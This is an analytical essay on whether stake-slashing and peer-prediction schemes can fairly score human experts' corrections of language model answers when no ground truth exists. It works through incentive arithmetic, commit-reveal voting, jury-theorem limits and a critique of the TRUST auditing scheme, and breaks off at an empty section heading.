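# Can stake slashing judge the quality of expert corrections when there is no ground truth?

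## How a stake-slashing scheme for expert corrections works

Stake slashing is a way to enforce quality by requiring a deposit. Participants put down a stake of money or tokens in advance, and part or all of it is taken, or slashed, if their work fails a test. Blockchain networks use this method to penalize faults by the computers that maintain a shared ledger. Several projects have since applied it to human feedback for AI. Experts deposit a stake before they correct a model's answer and lose some of it if other experts reject the correction. Sapien's *Proof of Quality* describes one commercial version.

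Developers want such corrections for training language models. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers adjust a model using human judgements of its output. This data is expensive and uneven in quality. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a small contract at about $500,000 and expects buyers to throw out much of the early data because it is poor. Software can often check an answer in mathematics, but it usually can't in a niche craft or a narrow branch of medicine, where the developer may also employ nobody who could check it by hand. The penalty then depends on what other people think of the correction, and it is far from obvious that such a penalty can separate good corrections from bad ones.

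### One correction from start to finish

Suppose a museum technician asks a model how to close a crack in the soundboard of an eighteenth-century harpsichord, and the model recommends epoxy. A conservator who has repaired many such instruments disagrees, because epoxy is hard to remove and a later restorer may want to undo the repair. As the contributor, she deposits, say, $20 and submits a correction that recommends animal glue and a thin strip of matching wood.

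Her correction goes to a panel of validators, people or programs that judge whether to accept it. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic version of this step, in which a network of auditors checks the reasoning of AI systems. Each auditor also holds a stake. Software draws the panel at random, with odds proportional to stake, and every member votes pass or fail. An item passes when the members who vote for it hold at least 66 percent of the panel's stake. On a panel of five with equal stakes, that takes four votes, since three members hold only 60 percent.

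If the correction passes, the contributor gets her deposit back with a reward, and the correction enters the training data, commonly as a pair with her version marked as preferred and the model's original as rejected. If it fails, she loses some or all of the $20. A pass doesn't establish that the correction is the best answer, because, as Lambert points out, the preferred answer in such data is often just the better of the alternatives shown. The panel could accept animal glue because it is better than epoxy, even if every member would have done something else.

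The verdict also determines the validators' rewards and penalties, and the lack of ground truth matters most here. Ground truth means a right answer that someone can establish independently of the people whose money is at risk. Without it, designers fall back on agreement scoring, which pays or slashes people according to whether they match the panel or each other. *PolyLink* (2025), a design for running language models on scattered devices, slashes any validator whose quality score is more than a set distance from the panel's median. *PromptChain* (2025), a proposal for trading AI prompts, defines "incorrect" validations as those far from consensus. *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (2025) reduces a validator's share of the reward as its scores move away from the stake-weighted consensus, and calls closeness to that consensus "accuracy". Saying that such systems penalise inaccurate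 validators can therefore mislead readers, because the systems compare validators with each other rather than with the truth.

How people act under these rules depends on what they expect others to do, so economists look for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing alone. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper on a network whose validators score AI services, separates two standards for a good design. The stronger standard requires honest work to pay best whatever the others do, while the weaker requires this only when the others are honest too. A design that meets only the weaker standard can have other equilibria, including bad ones.

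### Sealing the votes

Matching the panel is easiest for a validator who can see how the panel is voting. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes validators who read others' published scores and submit those scores, or something derived from them, without evaluating anything. Opentensor noted that a copier could earn more than the honest validators. The standard countermeasure is commit-reveal, in which validators submit sealed votes before any vote is revealed.

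Commit-reveal works in two stages. First, the validator chooses a vote and a random number, called the salt. Software runs both through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that nobody can feasibly work backwards, and the validator publishes only that string as a commitment. After the deadline, all validators publish their votes and salts, and anyone can recompute the strings to confirm that they match. Opentensor compares this to sealed envelopes and says it works because the commitment is hiding, meaning others learn nothing about the vote before the reveal, and binding, meaning the voter cannot change the vote after committing. Without the salt, a pass-or-fail vote would have only two possible hashes, and a copier could compute both and see which one matches the published string.

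In UMA, a service whose token holders vote on disputed facts, each stage lasts 24 hours, according to *The Power of Blind Consensus* (2025). Designs also need a rule for validators who commit a vote but never reveal it, since otherwise a validator could watch the others reveal their votes and then withhold a losing one. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, such a validator forfeits the stake for that round. Kleros, an online court with staked jurors, ignores the vote and penalises the juror as if absent. The procedure is also inconvenient for jurors, who have to act twice at different times, so Kleros's developers made it optional, according to *KIP-27 Activate Commit and Reveal in General Court*, a proposal on the Kleros forum.

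Commit-reveal usefully stops people from copying votes, but it can't make anyone think about the soundboard. UMA's claim that hidden votes prevent collusion and oblige voters to do their own research seems too strong. During the first stage, a validator can show a colleague the vote and the salt, and the colleague can recompute the hash to confirm the vote. Five validators can also, without speaking to each other, vote the way they expect a typical panel to vote or paste the correction into the same chatbot.

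### Faults that leave proof and faults that do not

Slashing became known through proof-of-stake blockchains, where misconduct is easy to prove. A proof-of-stake blockchain is a shared ledger whose operators deposit tokens for the right to vote on the next block of transactions. (Blockchain writers also call these operators validators, but their job has little in common with judging corrections.) The classic offence is double-signing. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026), a survey of the Tendermint protocol that runs many such ledgers, defines it as signing two votes of the same type in the same round, either for two different blocks or one for a block and one for no block. The protocol assumes that nobody can forge another operator's signature, so the two signed votes are enough to prove the offence without relying on the other operators' opinions.

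Ethereum, the largest network of this type, works the same way. Its guide *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties* lists three slashable offences: signing two blocks for the same slot, and two kinds of contradictory vote. An operator who includes evidence of an offence in a block collects a reward. The Ethereum Foundation (2020) told prospective operators that slashing is reserved for those who act "in a provably destructive manner".

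Even on a blockchain, a lot of misconduct leaves no proof. An operator whose votes never arrive may be sabotaging the network or may have had a power cut. *STAKESURE* (2024) observes that no protocol can identify who is to blame for that type of failure and, partly for this reason, mainly analyses slashing for offences like double-signing. Ethereum normally penalises absence mildly, charging the operator an amount equal to the reward it would have earned for the missed votes.

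In a whitepaper on a token for digital work, Eigen Labs sorts faults by who can recognise them. Some can be proved mathematically, like double-signing. Others can't be proved by a program but are plain to any two reasonable observers, such as a report that one bitcoin costs one dollar. A third kind is visible only to the victim. A contributor who pastes a soup recipe into the harpsichord answer commits the second kind of fault, which a panel should recognise easily. But the two-observer test starts to fail for subtler errors, where expert knowledge becomes valuable. Eigen Labs also considers slashing anyone who departs from the majority, but rejects the idea because a dishonest majority could then slash an honest minority. On an expert panel, even an honest majority could wrongly slash the minority if its members share a mistake.

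Alston, Bugge and Lehr (2025) raise a similar concern in *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks*, drawing on the economics of the firm. A manager can use discretion when judging an employee's work, but a blockchain has no manager, so its designers must specify the penalties in advance. This is awkward when the work itself calls for discretion, as expert corrections do almost entirely, because it is often hard to tell afterwards whether someone broke a rule or exercised good judgement.

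Ethereum's penalty also grows with the number of operators who commit slashable offences around the same time, because simultaneous offences look like an attack, so an isolated offender loses little. Agreement scoring has the opposite effect, because a lone dissenter loses stake while a panel whose members all make the same error loses nothing.

### Three situations without ground truth

People say "no ground truth" about quite different predicaments, and the harpsichord supplies an example of each.

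In a costly-to-check case, the answer exists, but finding it takes more time or money than one correction is worth. Suppose a conservator corrects a chatbot's claim about which glue an object's original maker used. A laboratory could settle the question by analysing a sample, but nobody will pay for that for every correction.

In a known-later case, the answer becomes clear on its own after the panel has voted. If the contributor predicts that an epoxy repair will split again in the first dry winter, an operator willing to hold stakes until spring can slash based on whether it did and ignore the panel.

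In a contested case, competent experts disagree about what a good answer is. For example, some conservators would restore an old instrument so that people can hear it, while others would leave the old wood alone even though the instrument will never sound again. Neither laboratory tests nor seeing how the instrument holds up over a winter can settle this disagreement.

Opentensor proposes commit-reveal for tasks whose truth becomes known after a delay, such as weather prediction. For tasks without any ground truth, such as summarising a text, it turns to peer prediction, a family of scoring rules that reward reports for the information they give about other people's reports. Schemes for expert corrections use commit-reveal even in cases where the truth never becomes known.

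The distinction also affects how to read the numbers in a design. Huang and colleagues put the error rate of human experts at about 30 percent, which makes sense if a correct vote exists, as it does in costly-to-check and known-later cases. When two conservators disagree over whether to restore the harpsichord, there is no correct vote to measure their error against. In *Guessing Is Not Judging*, a critique of online courts with staked jurors, Hochgürtel (2026) argues that such courts should expect contested cases, because parties with an obvious answer would have settled. Something similar probably happens with corrections, because as models improve, plain errors become rarer and more of what experts still want to change will be a matter of judgement.

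### What reliable judgement would require

A panel should at least accept good corrections more often than bad ones. Suppose five validators with equal stakes err independently at the 30 percent rate. Under the two-thirds rule, a correction needs four votes. A good correction gets them 53 percent of the time, and a bad one 3 percent of the time. The panel therefore does discriminate, but it also rejects nearly half of the good corrections and slashes the people who made them. With nine validators, the acceptance rate for good corrections rises to 73 percent. However, Huang and colleagues allow for up to 10 percent of human auditors to be hostile and always vote wrongly. At that limit, only 63 percent of votes are correct on average, which is below the two-thirds threshold, so a very large panel would reject almost every good correction.

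Careful work also has to pay better than careless work. Let g be the chance that the panel accepts a careful correction and b the chance that it accepts a careless one. The reward is R, the slashed amount is L, and care costs the contributor an extra c in time. Careful work earns gR − (1 − g)L − c on average, and careless work earns bR − (1 − b)L. Care pays better when

(g − b)(R + L) > c.

A larger stake therefore magnifies the effect of the panel's ability to tell careful work from careless work. If the panel can't tell them apart, g equals b, and no stake is large enough. Satisfying the inequality also doesn't guarantee that anyone takes part. With a $20 reward, a $20 stake, care that costs $5 and the five-member panel above, careless contributors lose about $19 per correction on average and careful ones lose about $4, so a sensible conservator would not take part. The operator would have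 to raise the reward above roughly $27 to attract her.

The third requirement is that the scheme must not regularly slash people who are right when the majority is wrong. If errors are independent, a validator who votes correctly on the five-member panel will face a mistaken majority about 8 percent of the time, and steady rewards can cover those occasional losses. Shared errors are worse. If most of a field learned the same outdated rule from the same textbook, the few who know better lose their stake each time the rule comes up, and they soon learn to stop objecting. Hochgürtel says the resulting equilibrium can be "perfectly stable and perfectly wrong". In contested cases, where nobody is right in the ordinary sense, the scheme has to protect any position that a recognised school of practice would defend.

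These requirements are hard to meet, partly because the scheme may depend on the model being trained. Developers prefer to collect feedback on that model's own answers, since such data trains it best. The same model, or a closely related one, may then help judge the corrections, either as an official validator or because a human validator consults it unofficially. Another difficulty is that validators judge each other. The panel reviews the contributor's work, but nobody outside the panel reviews its judgments, and a second panel added to review the first would have the same problem.

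The last problem is drift towards safe and obvious corrections, which follows from the payoff formula. With a reward and a stake of $20 each and $5 worth of care, a correction is worth submitting only if its chance of acceptance exceeds 62.5 percent. Raising the stake to $60 to improve quality lifts that threshold to 81 percent. Contributors can still meet it by fixing spelling mistakes and wrong dates, but they will hold back corrections that very few people would recognise as right.

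## Theory: what people report when they are paid for agreeing

The scheme's payments give contributors a sensible reason to hold back unfamiliar corrections. Validators have a similar reason to vote for what they expect the panel to decide, whatever they think of the correction. Simple arithmetic shows both effects. Game theorists have proved that no payment rule can do much better unless its designer assumes something about what the participants know.

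### The contributor's bet

A contributor who submits a correction is betting on the panel's verdict. Let R be the reward for an accepted correction, P the amount slashed for a rejected one, and a the chance of acceptance. Leaving aside the time the work takes, submitting earns aR − (1 − a)P on average. Staying silent earns nothing, so submitting pays only if

a > P/(R + P).

Suppose the reward is $10 and the slash is $40. The break-even chance of acceptance is then 40/50, or 0.8. The harpsichord conservator has noticed two mistakes in the model's answer. One is a wrong century for the instrument, and panels accept corrections that obvious 95 percent of the time. Fixing it earns her 0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $40, or $7.50, on average.

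The other mistake is harder to see. She thinks an earlier repair has stopped the wood from moving, so gluing the crack will only make the board split somewhere else. She is 90 percent sure of this, but few validators have met the problem, so she puts the chance that they accept her correction at 60 percent. Submitting it would lose her $10 on average. If someone could score it against the truth, it would earn her an average of $5.

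The difference of $15 is the gap between her confidence and the acceptance rate, 0.3, multiplied by R + P. An operator who raises the slash to improve quality therefore widens it:

| Amount slashed | Break-even chance | Obvious correction | Rare correction, scored by the panel | Rare correction, scored against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50% | $9.00 | $2.00 | $8.00 |
| $40 | 80% | $7.50 | −$10.00 | $5.00 |
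| $90 | 90% | $5.00 | −$30.00 | $0.00 |

With a $10 slash she would submit both corrections, but with a $40 slash she would submit only the date. A large slash deters careless corrections only because they risk being rejected, and it deters an unfamiliar correction just as much if its chance of acceptance is the same. Someone who dislikes risk or can't spare $40 will want better than break-even odds and will submit even fewer corrections.

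Accurate scoring wouldn't remove the preference for obvious corrections either. Even when corrections are scored against the truth, the date earns $7.50 and the crack $5, so a conservator with time for only one fixes the date. The operator would have to raise the reward for the crack to about $12.80 with perfect scoring, or about $39 with the panel, to make her indifferent between them. If the crack takes three times as long to write up, those rewards become roughly $29 and $64. Pay therefore has to rise with the value of a correction, which somebody has to set, and in a niche field the obvious candidates are the same validators who failed to recognise the problem.

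### The validator's bet

Validators face a simpler version of the bet, because they have to vote one way or the other. Let m be the chance that the panel passes the correction. A validator who earns R for matching the verdict and loses P for missing it gets mR − (1 − m)P from a vote to pass and (1 − m)R − mP from a vote to fail. The difference is

(2m − 1)(R + P),

so she should vote to pass whenever m is above one half. The size of the stake affects how much she has riding on the vote but not which vote is better. (The formula treats the verdict as settled by the other members. When her own vote tips it, she matches it either way.)

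A validator's own opinion of the correction doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only if it helps her predict the other validators' votes, which it often does. If she finds a correction convincing and expects her colleagues to agree, she will vote honestly and get paid for it. Agreement scoring works well in that case, but not when she notices something she expects the others to miss.

### Common knowledge as the ceiling

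People used agreement scoring long before anyone combined it with tokens. In the ESP game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004, two players saw the same picture, typed words for it and scored when they typed the same word. The game produced labels for more than a hundred million images. Lehmann's (2025) review of more than 25 payment rules, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a player who recognises the animal in the picture as an Iberian lynx but types "lynx" because she doubts that her partner will know the species. Lehmann calls such games "disguised guessing games" because players earn most by guessing the majority's opinion.

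Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, worked out how much of the players' knowledge their reports reveal. They model knowledge as the ability to tell situations apart. Suppose an old joint might hold hide glue, fish glue, epoxy or white wood glue. One conservator can tell hide glue from fish glue by the smell when damp, but she can't tell the synthetic glues apart. Her colleague can tell epoxy from white glue, but not hide glue from fish glue. Together they could identify any of the four. The only distinction they share is animal against synthetic, so that is what they will report if they are paid for matching.

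In the formal model, each person's knowledge is a partition. It divides all possible situations into groups, and the person can't tell apart the situations within a group. Common knowledge is the finest partition that is at least as coarse as everyone's own. In plain terms, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a demanding standard. If both conservators could recognise fish glue but neither was sure that the other could, fish glue would not count.

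Waggoner and Chen prove that paying two people for agreement always has a strict equilibrium in which both give the correct answer according to their common knowledge. In a strict equilibrium, either person would lose money by changing their answer alone. The proof covers any question and requires only that the payment falls as the two answers move further apart. Slashing meets this condition because it only makes the payment fall more steeply. A panel has more than two members, but they are also drawn toward common knowledge, because each member's payoff depends on what the others will say, and the others can't report distinctions they are unable to make.

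Waggoner and Chen also show that no payment rule without verification can reliably elicit finer knowledge unless its designer restricts what the participants may know and how their knowledge is related. Peer prediction, the usual proposed fix, relies on such restrictions. Their earlier working paper, *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (2013), argues that agreement scoring can't be truthful in the usual sense but is still useful, because it elicits the correct answer according to what the players commonly know.

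How useful that is depends on the buyer. Someone labelling photographs for a search engine may be happy with "lynx". But a developer who pays specialists to correct a model wants knowledge the model doesn't already have. The knowledge that all specialists share, and know they share, is probably the part of a field that textbooks cover best, so the model has probably seen it.

Lehmann mentions one exception, the false-consensus effect, in which many people wrongly assume that the majority shares their beliefs. A player with this bias who believes the answer is "Iberian lynx" expects everyone else to type it, so she gives her honest answer. Experts seem less likely to have this bias, at least where it matters most. For example, a conservator who has spent years arguing with colleagues about old repairs knows that they disagree with her.

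Paying everyone a flat fee instead of rewarding agreement gives nobody a reason to lie, and Waggoner and Chen treat it as the natural choice for a designer who doesn't need strict incentives. But as Lehmann points out, a respondent who earns the same whatever she reports also has no financial reason to do the work. Agreement scoring is an attempt to pay for effort, but it also distorts what people report.

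### Schelling points and sealed votes

People who want to match each other without talking look for an answer that stands out. Economists call it a Schelling point, after Thomas Schelling, who asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place. Many chose Grand Central Station, whose only special merit as a meeting place was that others would think of it too. UMA and Kleros rely on Schelling points to settle disputes, on the theory that the truth is the answer that stands out most.

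This theory is plausible for the date of a harpsichord, since anyone who looks it up will find the same century. For an unfamiliar claim about old repairs, other things may stand out more. Validators could all favour the longer answer, the more confident one, or the one a popular chatbot prefers. These signals are easy to observe, so validators can agree on them without judging quality.

Once a panel has settled on a signal that takes little effort to follow, a validator can't profit by judging the corrections carefully instead. Suppose the other four members vote as a chatbot advises, and the validator rewards and slashes are again $10 and $40. If she follows the chatbot too, she earns $10 every time. If she reads each correction and her judgement agrees with the chatbot's in 80 percent of cases, she does more work and earns an average of 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $40 = $0. This is an uninformative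 equilibrium, in which everyone votes without looking at the work. Waggoner and Chen show that such equilibria are virtually impossible to avoid in any scheme without verification.

Commit-reveal stops participants from copying each other's answers, but they can still guess what others will report from a rough idea of what people in the field usually say. Waggoner and Chen assume that the designer asks each player separately and at the same time, so their limit applies even when every answer stays secret until the reveal. Secrecy can also fail if participants share their answers beforehand. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) assumes that participants can talk to each other freely before they decide, and that the program holding the money has no information about the world.

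Huang and colleagues write that their commit-reveal procedure ensures that auditors vote independently, which is true in the sense that no auditor sees another's vote. But votes are statistically independent only if knowing that one is wrong tells you nothing about the others. Sealed votes may not meet this condition, because auditors who learned from the same textbook may make the same errors.

Trying to predict each other can lead panel members away from an answer they all believe is right. Waggoner and Chen imagine two players who each start from a truthful answer and then repeatedly work out the best reply to the other's latest answer. When the question asks for an average, this reasoning leads them to the common-knowledge answer. But when it asks which of two outcomes is more likely, a question similar to a pass-or-fail vote, both can end up reporting the wrong outcome even if both are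 almost certain of the right one.

Suppose, for example, that corrections come in a thousand grades and only grade 1 deserves to fail. Each grade is very slightly more common than the next. Amanda recognises grade 1, but she can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5, and so on. Ben can't tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, and so on. When Ben sees a 1 or a 2, he votes to fail it, since 1 is a little more likely. When Amanda sees a 2 or a 3, she knows the correction is good. But Ben would fail a 2, and 2 is a little more likely than 3, so she votes to fail it too, to match him. Ben then has the same reason to fail a 3 or a 4, and the reasoning repeats up the grades until they both reject excellent corrections. Real validators won't reason through a thousand steps, but they may well take the first two or three, and then they would reject good corrections that look a bit like bad ones.

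### When a larger panel makes things worse

The usual defence of voting is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If every juror is right more often than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows. Huang and colleagues prove a version of it. For k auditors who each err with probability ε below one half, with no hostile members, they show that the chance of a wrong majority is at most

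exp(−2k(0.5 − ε)²).

If each auditor errs 30 percent of the time, this bound puts the chance of a wrong majority at no more than 57 percent with seven auditors and 19 percent with twenty-one. The bound is loose, since the actual chances are about 13 percent and under 3 percent. If the assumptions hold, a developer can reach almost any accuracy by adding auditors.

The competence assumption fails for exactly the corrections that a developer most needs experts for. Suppose only 30 percent of validators would recognise a rare correction as right. A single validator picked at random would accept it 30 percent of the time, but a majority vote would accept it only 16 percent of the time with five validators and 5 percent with fifteen. The theorem works in reverse here because a larger panel more reliably reproduces the field's prevailing opinion, which is wrong. A two-thirds rule lowers the figures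 to 3 percent for five validators and 0.4 percent for fifteen.

The voting rule also increases the agreement a contributor needs. With a $10 reward and a $40 slash, she needs an 80 percent chance of acceptance to break even. If five validators vote independently under the two-thirds rule, each must have about an 83 percent chance of accepting her correction. A simple majority rule would lower this to about 67 percent. Under either rule, a correction that 60 percent of specialists in the field would endorse isn't worth submitting.

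Independence matters just as much, and an average error rate can conceal that errors are not independent. Suppose one item in five involves a rule that most of the field has learned wrongly. Validators get those items wrong 90 percent of the time and the other items wrong 15 percent of the time, so the average error rate is still 30 percent. If errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 84 percent of the time and a majority of fifteen 95 percent. With the shared mistake, the figures are 78 and 80 percent. Adding more validators cannot raise accuracy above 80 percent, because the panel gets nearly every item in that fifth wrong. Someone who looks only at how often the validators agree will see a panel growing more unanimous.

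The theorem also assumes that jurors vote for what they believe, though people who quote it tend to leave this unstated. Agreement scoring gives jurors a reason not to. If fifteen validators each vote for what they expect a typical conservator to say, the developer has paid fifteen people for what is effectively a single guess about conservators' views.

### The TRUST guarantee

Huang and colleagues have made what is probably the most explicit recent attempt to prove that staking rewards good judgement. Under their rule, an auditor earns R for a correct vote. For an incorrect vote the auditor loses P with a certain probability, which is higher for auditors with a poor record, and otherwise gets nothing. In their worked example R is 6, P is 8, honest auditors err 30 percent of the time, and the slashing probability is at most 0.5. An honest auditor then earns at least

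0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 × 0.5 = 3

per segment, a segment being one step of an AI system's reasoning. A malicious auditor loses 4.

Their Safety-Profitability Theorem extends these averages to a bound on the chance that an honest auditor loses money. If the reward is large enough compared with the penalty, and the slashing probability never falls too low, that chance shrinks exponentially with the number of segments. Over 24 hours it is below one in 10⁸⁰. This assumes 1,440 segments, or one a minute around the clock, which would be demanding for a human expert. In 2025 Huang and colleagues set the minimum slashing probability at 0.2. In 2026 they found that the theorem's condition required at least 0.33, and raised the minimum to 0.35.

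The guarantee depends on what counts as a correct vote. The 2026 version defines an incorrect vote as one "that disagrees with consensus", but the 0.7 in the calculation is an honest auditor's chance of being right about the segment. This equals the chance of matching the consensus only if the consensus is always right, which the scheme was supposed to establish. The proof also assumes that a malicious auditor always votes incorrectly. Under the 2026 definition, such an auditor always disagrees with the consensus and so predictably loses money. In the rare case where only 30 percent of the field recognises the correct answer, honest experts who vote for it usually disagree with the consensus too.

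How often is the consensus right? Huang and colleagues give a figure for five human auditors of whom four must agree, with a 30 percent error rate and a 10 percent chance that any given auditor is hostile. They print a pass probability of 0.847 for sound segments. Their own formula gives a very different answer. With 63 percent of votes correct on average, the chance of at least four correct votes out of five is

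5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.39.

So the panel would reject about six sound segments in ten. Even without hostile auditors, it would accept only the 53 percent calculated earlier. The printed value is closest to 0.837, the result for a simple majority of five with no hostile members, so it may come from a mistake about the quorum. Huang and colleagues also state that the guarantee holds with up to 30 percent hostile human auditors, but at that level the same formula gives 0.18.

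The error matters less for their planned system than it would for expert corrections. They expect to send only 5 to 10 percent of the work to humans. The rest would go to programs, with an assumed error rate of zero, and language models, with an assumed error rate of 5 percent. A chain of reasoning passes if enough of its segments pass, and they recommend a threshold between 55 and 75 percent of the total weight. A sound chain can therefore reach the threshold through its automated checks even if a few human checks are unreliable. In a niche craft, humans would have to judge nearly everything. With a pass rate of 39 percent, the average sound chain would fall short of even the 55 percent threshold, and the theorem's safety condition could not hold.

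When a panel rejects most sound work, an auditor can also earn more by voting "fail" on everything than by judging honestly. On a panel of five auditors with no hostile members and the highest slashing probability, an honest auditor earns about 2.9 per segment, while one who votes "fail" every time without reading earns about 4.1. These figures assume that 80 percent of segments are sound, which is within the 70 to 85 percent range that Huang and colleagues give for typical AI reasoning. Once she votes "fail", a segment can pass only if all four other auditors approve it, so she is on the winning side for 76 percent of sound segments and nearly all unsound ones. If all five auditors did the same, no segment would ever pass, and each auditor would collect the full reward of 6 every time.

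This calculation takes "consensus" to mean the verdict under the two-thirds rule. If it means the view of the simple majority, honest voting earns about 3.5 and blanket rejection about 0.6, so a designer can fairly easily remove the incentive to reject everything. But even then, someone who votes by coin toss matches the consensus at least half the time and earns an average of 1 or more per segment at the example's rates, so the slash is too small to drive out people who vote without looking at the corrections.

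In the 2025 version, Huang and colleagues consider free riders who approve everything, and they accept that this is profitable until the auditor's reputation decays. They propose planting segments with known errors and watching for auditors whose approval rate stays high however hard the segment is. An auditor who rejects everything would get every planted error right, although a similar check on rejection rates might catch her. Reputation is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because in the 2026 version it too rises when a vote matches the consensus. An expert who keeps noticing what the others miss therefore gets a poor record, which makes the scheme more likely to slash her each time she dissents.

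The experiments don't test the case without ground truth. Huang and colleagues ran the 2025 system on 200 problems whose reasoning steps already had correct labels, and it reached 72.4 percent accuracy, compared with 68.7 percent for a majority vote of language models. When they simulated corruption by flipping a fifth of the votes, accuracy fell to 63.4 percent. In a smaller study, 15 doctoral students in computer science helped to audit solutions to 10 school mathematics problems. The combined system had an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for humans alone. (F1 accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) Any of the students could find the right answers to school mathematics problems, so the audit needed only common knowledge. These results support splitting work between people and machines, but they give little evidence about whether slashing can recognise an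 unusual expert.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes independent errors and that in practice errors may be correlated, "for example when multiple LLMs make similar mistakes". They suggest using models from different families, adding correlation terms to the pass probability, and replacing their bounds with ones that tolerate weak dependence. These suggestions are reasonable for models. For human experts, the equivalent of using different model families would be to draw validators from schools of practice that don't share teachers or textbooks, but a field small enough to lack ground truth may have only one such school. Correlation terms would make the predicted accuracy more realistic, but they wouldn't change the payment rule, so the conservator who is right about the old repair would still lose her stake.

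## Theory: rewarding informative agreement

Peer prediction is an attempt to pay validators more when they agree in a way that would be unlikely unless both had examined the correction, and little or nothing when anyone could have expected them to agree.

These rules work only with answers from a short fixed list, such as "sound" and "unsound". In a correction scheme, they can therefore score the validators' votes but not the contributor's text. The contributor still depends on the panel's verdict, so the rules help her only if they improve that verdict.

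### Turning a vote into a forecast

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the first rule of this kind in 2005. As Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown explain in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), the operator uses a validator's vote to forecast a colleague's vote, then pays the validator according to how accurate the forecast is. The payment follows a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster earns the most on average by stating the probabilities she actually believes.

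Suppose that 80 percent of corrections are sound and that each validator judges correctly 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. A validator who finds a correction sound can expect a colleague to agree 76.5 percent of the time. One who finds it unsound can expect agreement only half the time, because sound corrections are so common that half of those she judges unsound are sound.

Suppose the payment is $10 minus $10 times the squared error of the forecast. A vote of "sound" becomes a forecast of 76.5 percent that the colleague will say "sound", which pays $9.45 if the colleague does and $4.15 if not. A vote of "unsound" becomes a forecast of 50 percent, which pays $7.50 either way. A validator who finds the correction unsound earns $7.50 by saying so and $6.80 on average by lying. If she finds it sound, she earns $8.20 on average by saying so and $7.50 by lying. She therefore earns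 more by being honest in both cases, provided that the colleague is honest too.

The operator has to know the percentages, though. If 95 percent of corrections are sound but the operator still assumes 80, a validator who finds one unsound should expect her colleague to call it sound about 70 percent of the time. Lying then earns her $7.84 on average, more than the $7.50 she would earn by reporting honestly. Without ground truth, it's hard to see where the operator would get the right figures.

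Even with the right figures, validators can earn more by not looking at the corrections. If they all say "sound" every time, each earns $9.45 per correction, against an average of $7.98 if all are honest, and nobody gains by changing alone. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that this problem is general. With two people, one yes-or-no item and no information beyond their votes, every rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

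### Answers more common than predicted

With Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, the operator doesn't need to know the percentages. Each person gives an answer and forecasts how everyone else will answer. People earn money for accurate forecasts. For their answer, they earn the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share of the votes to its predicted share, which is the geometric average of the forecasts. An answer that is more common than predicted therefore scores above zero, even if most people rejected it.

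This could help an expert minority. Suppose 30 percent of a large group of conservators recognise that the correction about the old repair is right. They know that the problem is obscure, so they predict a 30 percent share for "right". The other 70 percent have never met the problem and expect hardly anyone to defend the correction. If they predict 5 percent, the average forecast is 8.6 percent, and the minority's answer is about three and a half times as common as predicted. The result depends heavily on what the majority expects:

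| Share the majority predicts for "right" | Score for answering "right" | Score for answering "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.25 | −0.21 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.20 | 0.11 |

The experts benefit only if the majority underestimates how many people disagree with it. They lose this advantage once the dispute is well known, and they lose money if the majority has read so much about it that it overestimates the number of dissenters. A mistaken minority can also earn the reward. If 30 percent of conservators had picked up a false idea from a video that the rest had never seen, they would score the same 1.25.

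The assumptions of Prelec's theory exclude that last case. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, note that the method requires people's private information to be independent given the true state of the world. A video or textbook that misleads many people violates this requirement, and the resulting errors are the ones an operator would most like to catch.

Small panels are another difficulty. According to *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016), the original method needs a very large number of participants. Its analysis also shows only that honest answers earn at least as much as the alternatives, so other strategies may earn just as much. Later variants work with a few people, though some allow only two answers. Forecasts are also awkward to collect. Shnayder and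 colleagues prefer rules that ask only for votes, partly because people reason badly about probabilities.

Paying the minority well doesn't by itself get the correction accepted. The panel has still voted 70 to 30 against it, so the contributor loses her stake unless the operator bases the verdict on the scores instead of the vote.

### Subtracting agreement by chance

In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a way to discourage blank voting without asking for forecasts. Under their rule, two validators each judge a batch of corrections, with at least one in common, and the operator secretly picks a shared correction to score. Both validators earn a point if their votes on it match. The operator then compares the first validator's vote on a second correction with the other validator's vote on a third, and subtracts a point from each if those votes match. Votes on unrelated corrections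 can match only by chance or habit, so the subtraction removes the reward for habit.

With the same figures as before, two honest validators both say "sound" about 52 percent of corrections and both say "unsound" about 16 percent, so they agree on 68 percent. Each of them also happens to say "sound" 68 percent of the time overall. On different corrections they therefore match with probability 0.68² + 0.32², or 56.5 percent, and their average score is

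0.680 − 0.565 = 0.115.

Validators who always say "sound" agree on every correction, but their reports also match across every pair of different corrections, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Under plain agreement scoring they would have done best, because they matched every time, while the honest pair matched about two times in three.

Validators must not know which correction carries the bonus, because they could then agree to call it sound and answer differently on the others. The operator therefore assigns the roles at random after the votes are in and shows each validator the batch in a different order.

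### Answers that are close but not equal

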